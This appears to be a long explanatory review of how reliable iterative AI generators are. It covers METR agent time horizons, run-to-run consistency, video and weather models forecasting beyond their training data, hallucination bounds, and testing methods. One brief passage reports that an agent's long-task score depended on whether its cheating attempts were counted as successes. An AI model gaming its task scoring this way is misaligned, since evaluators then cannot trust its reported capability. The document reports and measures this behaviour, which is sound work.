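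Those are roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. After enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

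### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that one number per agent could explain METR's early results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, its success rate halves with each additional 50% horizon, just as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

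This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. According to Forethought's edition of the paper, one reason to expect such a curve is that a task consists of many steps, and failure at any step can end the attempt.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour of work and completes 25% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 16 · log₂(1.25), or about 5 hours. The constant-failure-rate model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is about 32% of its 50% horizon.

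The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates. The GPT-5 figures are from August 2025, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The last three rows are alternative fits that METR corrected for errors in the recorded task lengths.

| Agent and fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
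| Opus 4.6, standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Opus 4.6, standard curve, corrected | 7 h 38 min | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Opus 4.6, same steepness for all models, corrected | 7 h 51 min | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Opus 4.6, Weibull curve, corrected | 6 h 49 min | 2 h 12 min | 1 h 14 min |

Every estimate is well below the prediction. At the ratios in the table, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 1.5 to 3 hours, rather than the predicted 5.

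Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull curve, which statisticians use for lifetimes. This is the stretched exponential from the previous section, with human time in place of output length and κ in place of γ. It lets the failure rate change with length, and κ = 1 gives the half-life model. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the tasks. The failure rate per hour therefore falls as tasks get longer, whereas on long sums and letter replacements, which show the accuracy cliff, the failure rate rises with length. Because of this analysis, Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An extra parameter always improves a curve's fit, but Ord found it convincing that κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

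The next table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The Weibull column uses κ = 0.6 and METR's curve uses β = 0.73, so the two agree at an 80% success rate.

| Success rate | Half-life model | Weibull curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14 min | 50 s | 1 min 50 s |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 10% | 53 h | 118 h | 320 h |

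The data don't show which of the last two columns is more accurate. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted seven others better. Ord notes that, with parameters fitted to real agents, the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon can differ by a factor of 20. Such high success rates matter most for work in which failures are expensive.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

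The data show that long tasks fail less often per hour than short ones. Each data point is a separate task, and t is the time a person needs for it. Neither curve follows an agent through a run, so the falling failure rate doesn't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they work, for instance because early tests have confirmed their approach.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, as with the easy and hard prompts discussed earlier. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing per hour on half of all tasks and a constant 20% chance on the other half. Over all tasks, its 50% horizon is 10.4 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.1 hours. From the same 50% horizon, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 3.3 hours.

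Repeated attempts suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent succeeded on all six attempts for about a third of the tasks, failed on all six for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 models. A model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent and success depended only on the task's length.

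This changes what a 50% success rate implies about repeated attempts. Suppose an agent always succeeds on one third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. With six attempts at each task, it solves 66% of tasks at least once and 34% every time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, those figures would be 98% and 2%. So retrying helps much less than the half-life model implies, and an agent that has already done a task reliably is more likely to succeed at it again.

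### How firm the figures are for the longest tasks

Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of these. It estimates that an expert's guess at a task's length is within a factor of four of the true value 80% of the time. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

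Because there are few long tasks, a handful of results can also move the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) quotes METR's range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that METR has published reduces the model's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it did well on a few optimisation tasks among them.

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can account for occasional failures on trivial tasks only by becoming shallower everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. The fitting therefore explains only part of the gap between the half-life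 model and the estimates, since a 9-hour half-life would still imply an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours.

Cheating has also made these estimates less certain. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's June 2026 long-task estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

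The trend over time is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

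The tasks also favour agents because a program can check the results, and agents can often run similar checks as they work. In an essay on the method's limits, METR (2026) notes that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some measures but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

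### Conversations and simulated businesses

Feedback can also mislead an agent. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one per turn. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss came from greater variation between repeated conversations, and only a little from lower performance in the best ones. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, propose a full answer too early and keep it when later turns contradicted it, much like the models that defended a wrong first answer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

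*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested much longer runs, in which an agent managed a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was easy. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model went off course in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order, and rarely recovered. The failures did not cluster around the time when the context window filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, but they are still useful examples of chains in which the model failed to use the feedback it kept receiving from its environment.

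### Consistency across repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how consistently agents repeat their own results. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times.

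Their score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while four successes out of five give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The score therefore measures consistency separately from ability. Wherever possible, they set the models to choose the most likely token each time, which removes deliberate randomness. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. If a rounding difference changes a single early token, the agent can issue a different command, get a different result and proceed differently from there.

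Consistency was low for all models, and the newest were not reliably better on both sets. The agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months, but the group's overall score, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose only slightly, with a moderate gain in customer service and a barely visible one on GAIA. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the group's public results page, reports the same pattern.

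These results are compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of cases were unanimous. Their data include many old models attempting tasks far beyond their abilities, and those attempts are unanimous because they all fail. The Princeton score also falls steeply after a single deviation.

Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures, such as a request that timed out, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Unlike a tool failure, a misunderstood instruction doesn't produce an error message. The agents' stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they did not get better at telling which of their attempts had failed. An agent that can't tell its failed attempts from its successful ones doesn't know when to check its work or ask for help.

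The study covers fewer than 200 tasks and one set of tools per benchmark, and the authors say other tools could change the results. Another language model assigned the safety scores. Recent models broke fewer rules in customer service, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### Length and difficulty

Long tasks also tend to be hard in other ways, and none of these measurements can fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Hamilton points out that in METR's data, human time and difficulty are practically the same variable. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, where a small change in the success rate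 moves the horizon a lot.

A success rate that falls with task length is weak evidence that errors compound, because the agent may have reached a step that is too hard for it even when all its earlier work is correct.

Agents could fail long tasks because the later steps are hard or because earlier errors carry forward. An experiment could distinguish these causes by starting some agents from a correct, half-finished version of a task and others from their own work at the same point. If the agents continuing their own work finish less often, earlier errors are contributing to the failures. If both groups finish equally often, the difficulty is in the second half itself.

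## Tests on conditions left out of the training data

An agent can also fail because a single step is unlike anything in its training data. To measure the error at such a step, researchers either remove a known region from the data before training or test the model on later events outside the data's range, then compare its output with the truth. Removing a region is the cleaner test because researchers can train a second model on the full data to see what the missing examples would have contributed.

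Suppose a model has seen videos of red balls and blue squares that move at speeds of 1 to 2 or 3 to 4. Predicting the path of a red ball at speed 2.5 is *interpolation*, because the training data contain both slower and faster red balls. A blue ball is a new combination of a familiar color and shape. A red ball at speed 6 requires *extrapolation* beyond the observed range.

### Simulated balls and collisions

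Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran all three tests with videos from a simulator, so the correct motion was known exactly. They trained models with 22 to 310 million parameters on up to 3 million clips of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding or a ball falling in an arc. Each model received the first three frames and generated the rest, and a program measured the balls' speed from the pixels.

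For constant motion, the 310-million-parameter model had an average speed error of 0.012 on new clips within the training range, close to the 0.010 error that the measurement itself gives on correct videos. Outside the training range of speeds and sizes, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce it. A medium-sized model had errors outside the range of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips. These models denoise all the frames of a clip together, so drift from one frame to the next can't explain the failure.

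New combinations were easier to learn. Kang and colleagues used a second simulator, in which objects fall and hit one another. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips of each. People then judged which of the generated videos were physically implausible.

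| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations included every pair of object types, so seeing how any two objects interact was not enough to predict how four would behave together. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data. Their experiment increased both together, but the low error on familiar combinations suggests that the number of clips was not the main limit. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations generated implausible results for 24% of new scenes.

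How well the model interpolated depended on the width of the gap in the training speeds. When training covered only speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, a ball that started at a speed in between soon changed to a speed closer to one of those ranges. This is the opposite of mode interpolation, which moves samples into a gap in the data. When the gap was narrower, most balls kept their speed. In the collision test, Kang and colleagues cut square holes out of the range of speed pairs used for training. The error stayed small inside the holes but was large beyond the outer edge of the range.

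The models seemed to copy similar training clips instead of applying a general rule. A model trained on speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 made slower balls move too fast. When the training data also included mirrored clips, in which balls moved left, a slow ball moving right sometimes reversed direction after the first frames. In another test, a model trained only on red balls and blue squares received the opening frames of a blue ball, and the ball immediately turned into a square. A red square likewise turned into a ball, with no exceptions in 1,400 cases. In similar comparisons, the models matched clips by colour first, then by size, speed and shape.

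These were small models trained on simple shapes, and some of their errors came from the images themselves, in which a difference of about one pixel can determine whether a ball fits through a gap. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly finds that larger models reproduce regularities that usually agree with physics, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 396 eight-second videos covering 66 scenarios, from collisions to magnetism. A commercial model that does well on one of these scenarios may have seen many similar scenes in training. Text prompts add another problem. In an example from *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), an apple may fall only because the prompt included an instruction to make it fall.

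### Storms stronger than any in training

Researchers can use weather archives to run a removal test on real data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, a learned model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. Their training data came from ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest pressure in hectopascals (hPa), which is lower in stronger storms.

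Sun and colleagues trained five models on each of five versions of the 1979–2015 data. One was the full data. Another left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five. This also removed a quarter of the data, so a control version dropped the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. Of the remaining two versions, one removed strong storms only from the western Pacific and another only from the North Atlantic.

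The test covered 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, with forecasts started from 51 slightly different initial states. Models trained on the full or control data forecast the strengthening fairly well but underestimated the peaks. Forecasts from models trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and control models fell below 970 hPa, while every forecast from the models trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa.

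When a forecast started from a storm that had already passed the 988 hPa limit, the models trained without strong storms weakened it. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable. Common scores did not reveal the problem, because all three kinds of model were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

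Removing strong storms from only one ocean did much less harm. The models trained without strong western Pacific storms often forecast pressures well below 970 hPa there, and matched the full models on 3 of 13 storms. The models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also forecast strong storms in that ocean. Storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa remained in every training set, but they did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones. Those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones are driven by heat from condensing water. FourCastNet could forecast strong tropical cyclones in an ocean where its training data had none, but not tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data.

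Sun and colleagues tested one older model on one type of event, but they expect other learned weather models to have the same limitation. Newer models still underestimate strong cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An ensemble is a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. FGN, one of the three AI models, forecast location better for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak.

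Most storm tracks follow large-scale winds that are common in the data, which makes them easier to forecast than intensity. Rare tracks are harder to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that turned suddenly.

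Training on more data about strong storms can improve cyclone forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size had an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. Because the training data included strong storms, this result shows that learned models can forecast intensity well, but not that they can extrapolate.

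Researchers could make synthetic examples of storms that have never happened, though these would be only as reliable as the weather model that produces them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would send it west into the United States, like Hurricane Sandy. The resulting storm had a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's.

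### How a stable forecast can miss the extreme

Sun and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training, much as Ning and colleagues did for images, and found this essential for keeping long forecasts stable. The noise probably trains the model to pull unusual inputs back towards familiar ones, which corrects errors but can also weaken a real storm that lies outside the training range. It can't be the only cause of this weakening, since the models that had seen strong storms were trained with noise too.

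Suppose a storm's pressure falls by 4 hPa every six hours. A model trained on pressures down to 988 hPa reproduces this fall, but once its forecast drops below 988 hPa, each step also moves the forecast halfway back to that limit.

| Hours | True pressure | Forecast started at hour 0 | Forecast started at hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 988 | 988 | |
| 12 | 980 | 985 | |
| 24 | 972 | 984.3 | 972 |
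| 36 | 964 | 984.1 | 981 |

The forecast that starts at the limit levels off near 984 hPa, and the one that starts from a strong storm weakens it, as in the experiment. Two forecasts that start 1 hPa apart are 0.5 hPa apart after one step, so the amplification factor is 0.5. But the per-step error grows with the strength of the storm. From a correct input of 972 hPa, the model predicts 978 hPa for the next step, while the true value is 968 hPa. Forecasts from different starting points also converge on the same wrong pressure, so the members of an ensemble would agree closely and suggest more confidence than is justified.

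### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Another test uses events that broke local records after training ended. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified the heat, cold and wind records for each land grid cell and calendar month in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. In the 2020 data, they found 162,751 cases that broke heat records, 32,991 that broke cold records and 53,345 that broke wind records. These counts overstate the number of independent events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

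Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were mostly better on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost all lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that these models can't properly extrapolate.

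Two groups replied in October 2026. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that errors of this kind would grow even for an ideal forecast. The AI models learned to minimize squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with mean 38 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The ideal forecast is then 38 °C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 41.1 °C, so the forecast is 3.1 °C too low on average. On days that break it by at least 2 °C, the forecast is 4.7 °C too low on average.

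This explains why AI errors grow with the margin, but not why HRES did better. An ideal single run, drawn from the same bell curve, would also average 38 °C on record days, and its typical error would be 3.8 °C, larger than the 3.2 °C for the forecast of the average. HRES must therefore have had another advantage, such as better information about the starting weather, a tendency to forecast too many extremes, or being scored against data that favoured it.

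The choice of reference dataset affected which model did best on heat and cold records. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's own analyses of the weather at the start of each forecast. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against ERA5 for 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead. HRES was best when they scored all the models against the ECMWF analyses. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either dataset.

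Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the ECMWF analyses, but only 317,268 in both. They compared ensembles, which avoids the problem of scoring an average against a single run. The next table shows their results for record heat at lead times of 12 to 120 hours, scored against the ECMWF analyses.

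| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Typical error of the ensemble average on records |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C |
| ECMWF after statistical correction | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C |

A simple statistical correction closes the gap on these two measures, so a large part of the physics-based ensemble's disadvantage was a correctable bias. The AI models stayed ahead on scores that also count false alarms. They were also ahead at 5,778 weather stations, although about half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast.

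Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how far beyond the records this advantage extends. In forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles had 18% to 34% less error than the physics-based ensemble in the part of the forecast above the heat record. At two standard deviations beyond the record, they had 55% to 62% less error. But only 28 cases of heat were that extreme, and for those, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. Its advantage at that threshold came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The results for wind were mixed.

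These replies refute the general claim that AI models forecast records worse than physics-based models, at least for temperature, but they don't show that AI models can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the training data of a global model already includes it. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar events had occurred elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Sun and colleagues' test is harder because it removes strong tropical cyclones from the training data for the whole globe.

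### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can in principle extrapolate a law of motion, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for facts like birthdays. The analysis considers a model pretrained to match the distribution of its training text, which contains no errors. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, and "I don't know" is also a valid answer.

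The derivation has three steps:

1. Estimate how many questions are new. Pick a training example at random and check whether the rest of the data cover the same person. They don't if that person appears only once. The share of such examples, the *singleton rate*, therefore estimates the chance that a new question is about someone the data never mention. This is Alan Turing's estimate of unseen cases.
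2. Use the model to judge answers. Count an answer as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates. Then test this judge on a mixture of half true and half random wrong answers. Every wrong answer it accepts has a probability above 1/364, so the model must generate wrong answers at least as often as the judge accepts them. If the judge rejects true answers, a model that matches the training data must still give about as much probability to answers below the threshold. The few valid answers can take up little of it, so most goes to wrong ones. The error rate is therefore at least about twice the judge's rate of mistakes.
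3. Apply this to unseen people. The judge can't tell their true birthdays from wrong ones, so it is wrong half the time. Twice one half is 1, which means that the model gets nearly all of those questions wrong.

With probability at least 99%, the full result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, W is the number of wrong answers per question and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model and the training data give to answers above the threshold. Standard training pushes δ towards zero.

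Suppose 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons, W = 364, and δ = 0. The error rate is then at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also give a training method that keeps the error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million examples, the bound weakens to about 8%.

A model could memorize every singleton and still make these errors, because the errors concern people who never appear in the data. The result doesn't depend on generating one token at a time, so these errors don't come from compounding. An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier version gives no useful limit once the training corpus is too large compared with the number of possible unseen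 statements.

A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about people it has never seen. In the example, it would leave about 20% of questions unanswered, and δ would rise to about 0.2 because the model would no longer match the training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They argue that hallucinations persist after further training because most tests give no points for wrong answers or for "I don't know", so guessing is always better.

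One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then scores −6 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. This works only if the model can recognize which answers it doesn't know.

### What counts as outside the data

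All these tests depend on a definition of "outside the data". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predictions inside the hull count as interpolation and those outside it as extrapolation.

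Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, object that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. When there are fewer training points than dimensions, the hull is flat, like the triangle defined by three points in a room, and a new point placed at random will almost certainly miss it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore calls the hull test useless in that case. If almost every new image or text is outside the hull, the test can't explain why a model succeeds on some and fails on others.

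Zhang and colleagues instead counted a case as outside the data if at least one variable was beyond its own training range. This rule has a similar problem when there are many variables. With 1,000 training examples, a new value of one variable falls outside its range about 0.2% of the time. The chance that at least one variable falls outside is 86% for 1,000 independent variables and almost 100% for 10,000. In 2020, an average of about 220 land cells exceeded their heat record at each of the 732 times tested. Nearly every global weather map therefore contained something beyond the local training range, yet the AI models forecast most weather well.

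The definition is more useful when it covers only the variables that determine the correct output. Each of Kang and colleagues' short clips contains about 1.6 million pixel values, so nearly all test clips are probably outside the hull, including those that the models predicted almost perfectly. The large errors occurred when a ball's speed or size was outside its training range. The models also failed in a wide gap between training speeds, which lies inside the hull, so distance to the nearest training examples matters as well. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly reports that test images lie outside the training hull, but only by a limited distance.

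Nearby training examples help only if they follow the same rule as the missing ones. Storms outside the tropics had pressures as low as those of the missing cyclones, but a different mechanism drove them. Where there is no rule, as with people's birthdays, even the nearest examples don't help.

Researchers need to choose the relevant variables before a test, since calling an input "off distribution" because the model failed on it would be circular. They know these variables in a simulator and many of them in weather forecasting, but no list of the relevant variables exists for most of what people ask language models.

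## How to assess the reliability of an iterative generator

Nobody can list every condition a generator will meet in use, so developers have to infer its reliability from a limited set of tests. The tests that take the least computation score single steps. Developers give the model real text, real frames or real images with added noise, and compare each prediction with the true next step.

A generator can do very well on a test of one-step predictions and still produce poor long outputs, because the test uses true histories and averages over the data. Errors in regions with little data therefore barely affect the score, and the test can't show whether errors grow or fade over successive steps.

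### Step tests and full rollouts

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, steps fail independently, and one wrong step ruins the result. To succeed 99% of the time, the generator needs a per-step error rate e of about 0.00001, since (1 − e)^1000 must equal 0.99. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this takes about 300,000 test steps without a single error. This is because a generator with error rate e would complete n steps without an error with probability (1 − e)^n, which for small e falls below 5% when n is about 3/e.

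The same calculation works for whole runs. Since 0.99^n falls below 5% at n = 299, 300 rollouts without a failure support a success rate of at least 99%. They take 300,000 steps, about as many as the step test. But the rollouts also include the effects of feeding the model its own output, and the calculation doesn't require the steps within a run to be independent.

Rollouts also reflect the generator's ability to recover from errors. In the two-state chain with a 1% chance of error and a 10% chance of recovery per step, almost every run of 1,000 steps contains errors, yet 91% of runs are on course at the end. If only the final state matters, a limit of one error per 100,000 steps is far too strict for this generator.

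Even a good generator will often fail the 300-rollout test, which allows no failures. One with a true success rate of 99.5% would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% would pass 74% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs 473 rollouts to support the same conclusion.

The rollouts must also be independent. Repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result, as METR's data on agents showed. If attempts at a task always agreed, six attempts at each of 50 tasks would count as only 50 rollouts, not 300, and 50 successes support a success rate of just 94%.

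Step tests still help explain why rollouts fail. If the per-step error rate is 0.0001 and errors are independent and permanent, about 90% of 1,000-step runs should succeed. If only 70% succeed, errors are probably making further errors more likely. If 98% succeed, the generator is recovering from some errors.

A step test can also use more realistic histories. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which developers take conversations from earlier deployments, remove identifying details, have the new model write only the next reply, and check it for misbehaviour. They can predict the rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with what users later encounter. The method covers situations that no tester thought of. But the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, so the test can't show what happens when the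 new model's own flawed replies accumulate.

### Why a model's own likelihood is a poor alarm

Developers also want a warning sign for individual outputs. An obvious candidate is the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to an output, or the probability density if the data are continuous. If a model has learned the distribution of its training data, it should assign a low likelihood to anything unusual.

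In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that generative models often assign a higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to images like it. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one set of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to another. The table gives the average number of bits the model needs to encode each pixel value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

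| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the second row adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model, which was trained on CIFAR-10, assigned a typical image of a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generator, a variational autoencoder and a model that generates images pixel by pixel, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers.

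Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with standard deviation 1 for each of 3,072 pixel values, and is then given images whose values have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.5. These values are generally closer to the peaks of the curves, so encoding them takes about 0.54 fewer bits per value than encoding the training images. The model therefore gives the new images a much higher likelihood, even though they are unlike anything in the training data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) similarly found that simple images received higher likelihoods than complex ones. Correcting the likelihood for complexity made it much better at detecting out-of-distribution images.

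Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that an alarm should also react to likelihoods that are too high. Their argument rests on the *typical set*, the region where nearly all samples fall. In the bell-curve example, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units away from it. Sequences of tokens behave similarly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about ten million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but in practice it never appears, because so many sequences have about 60 heads.

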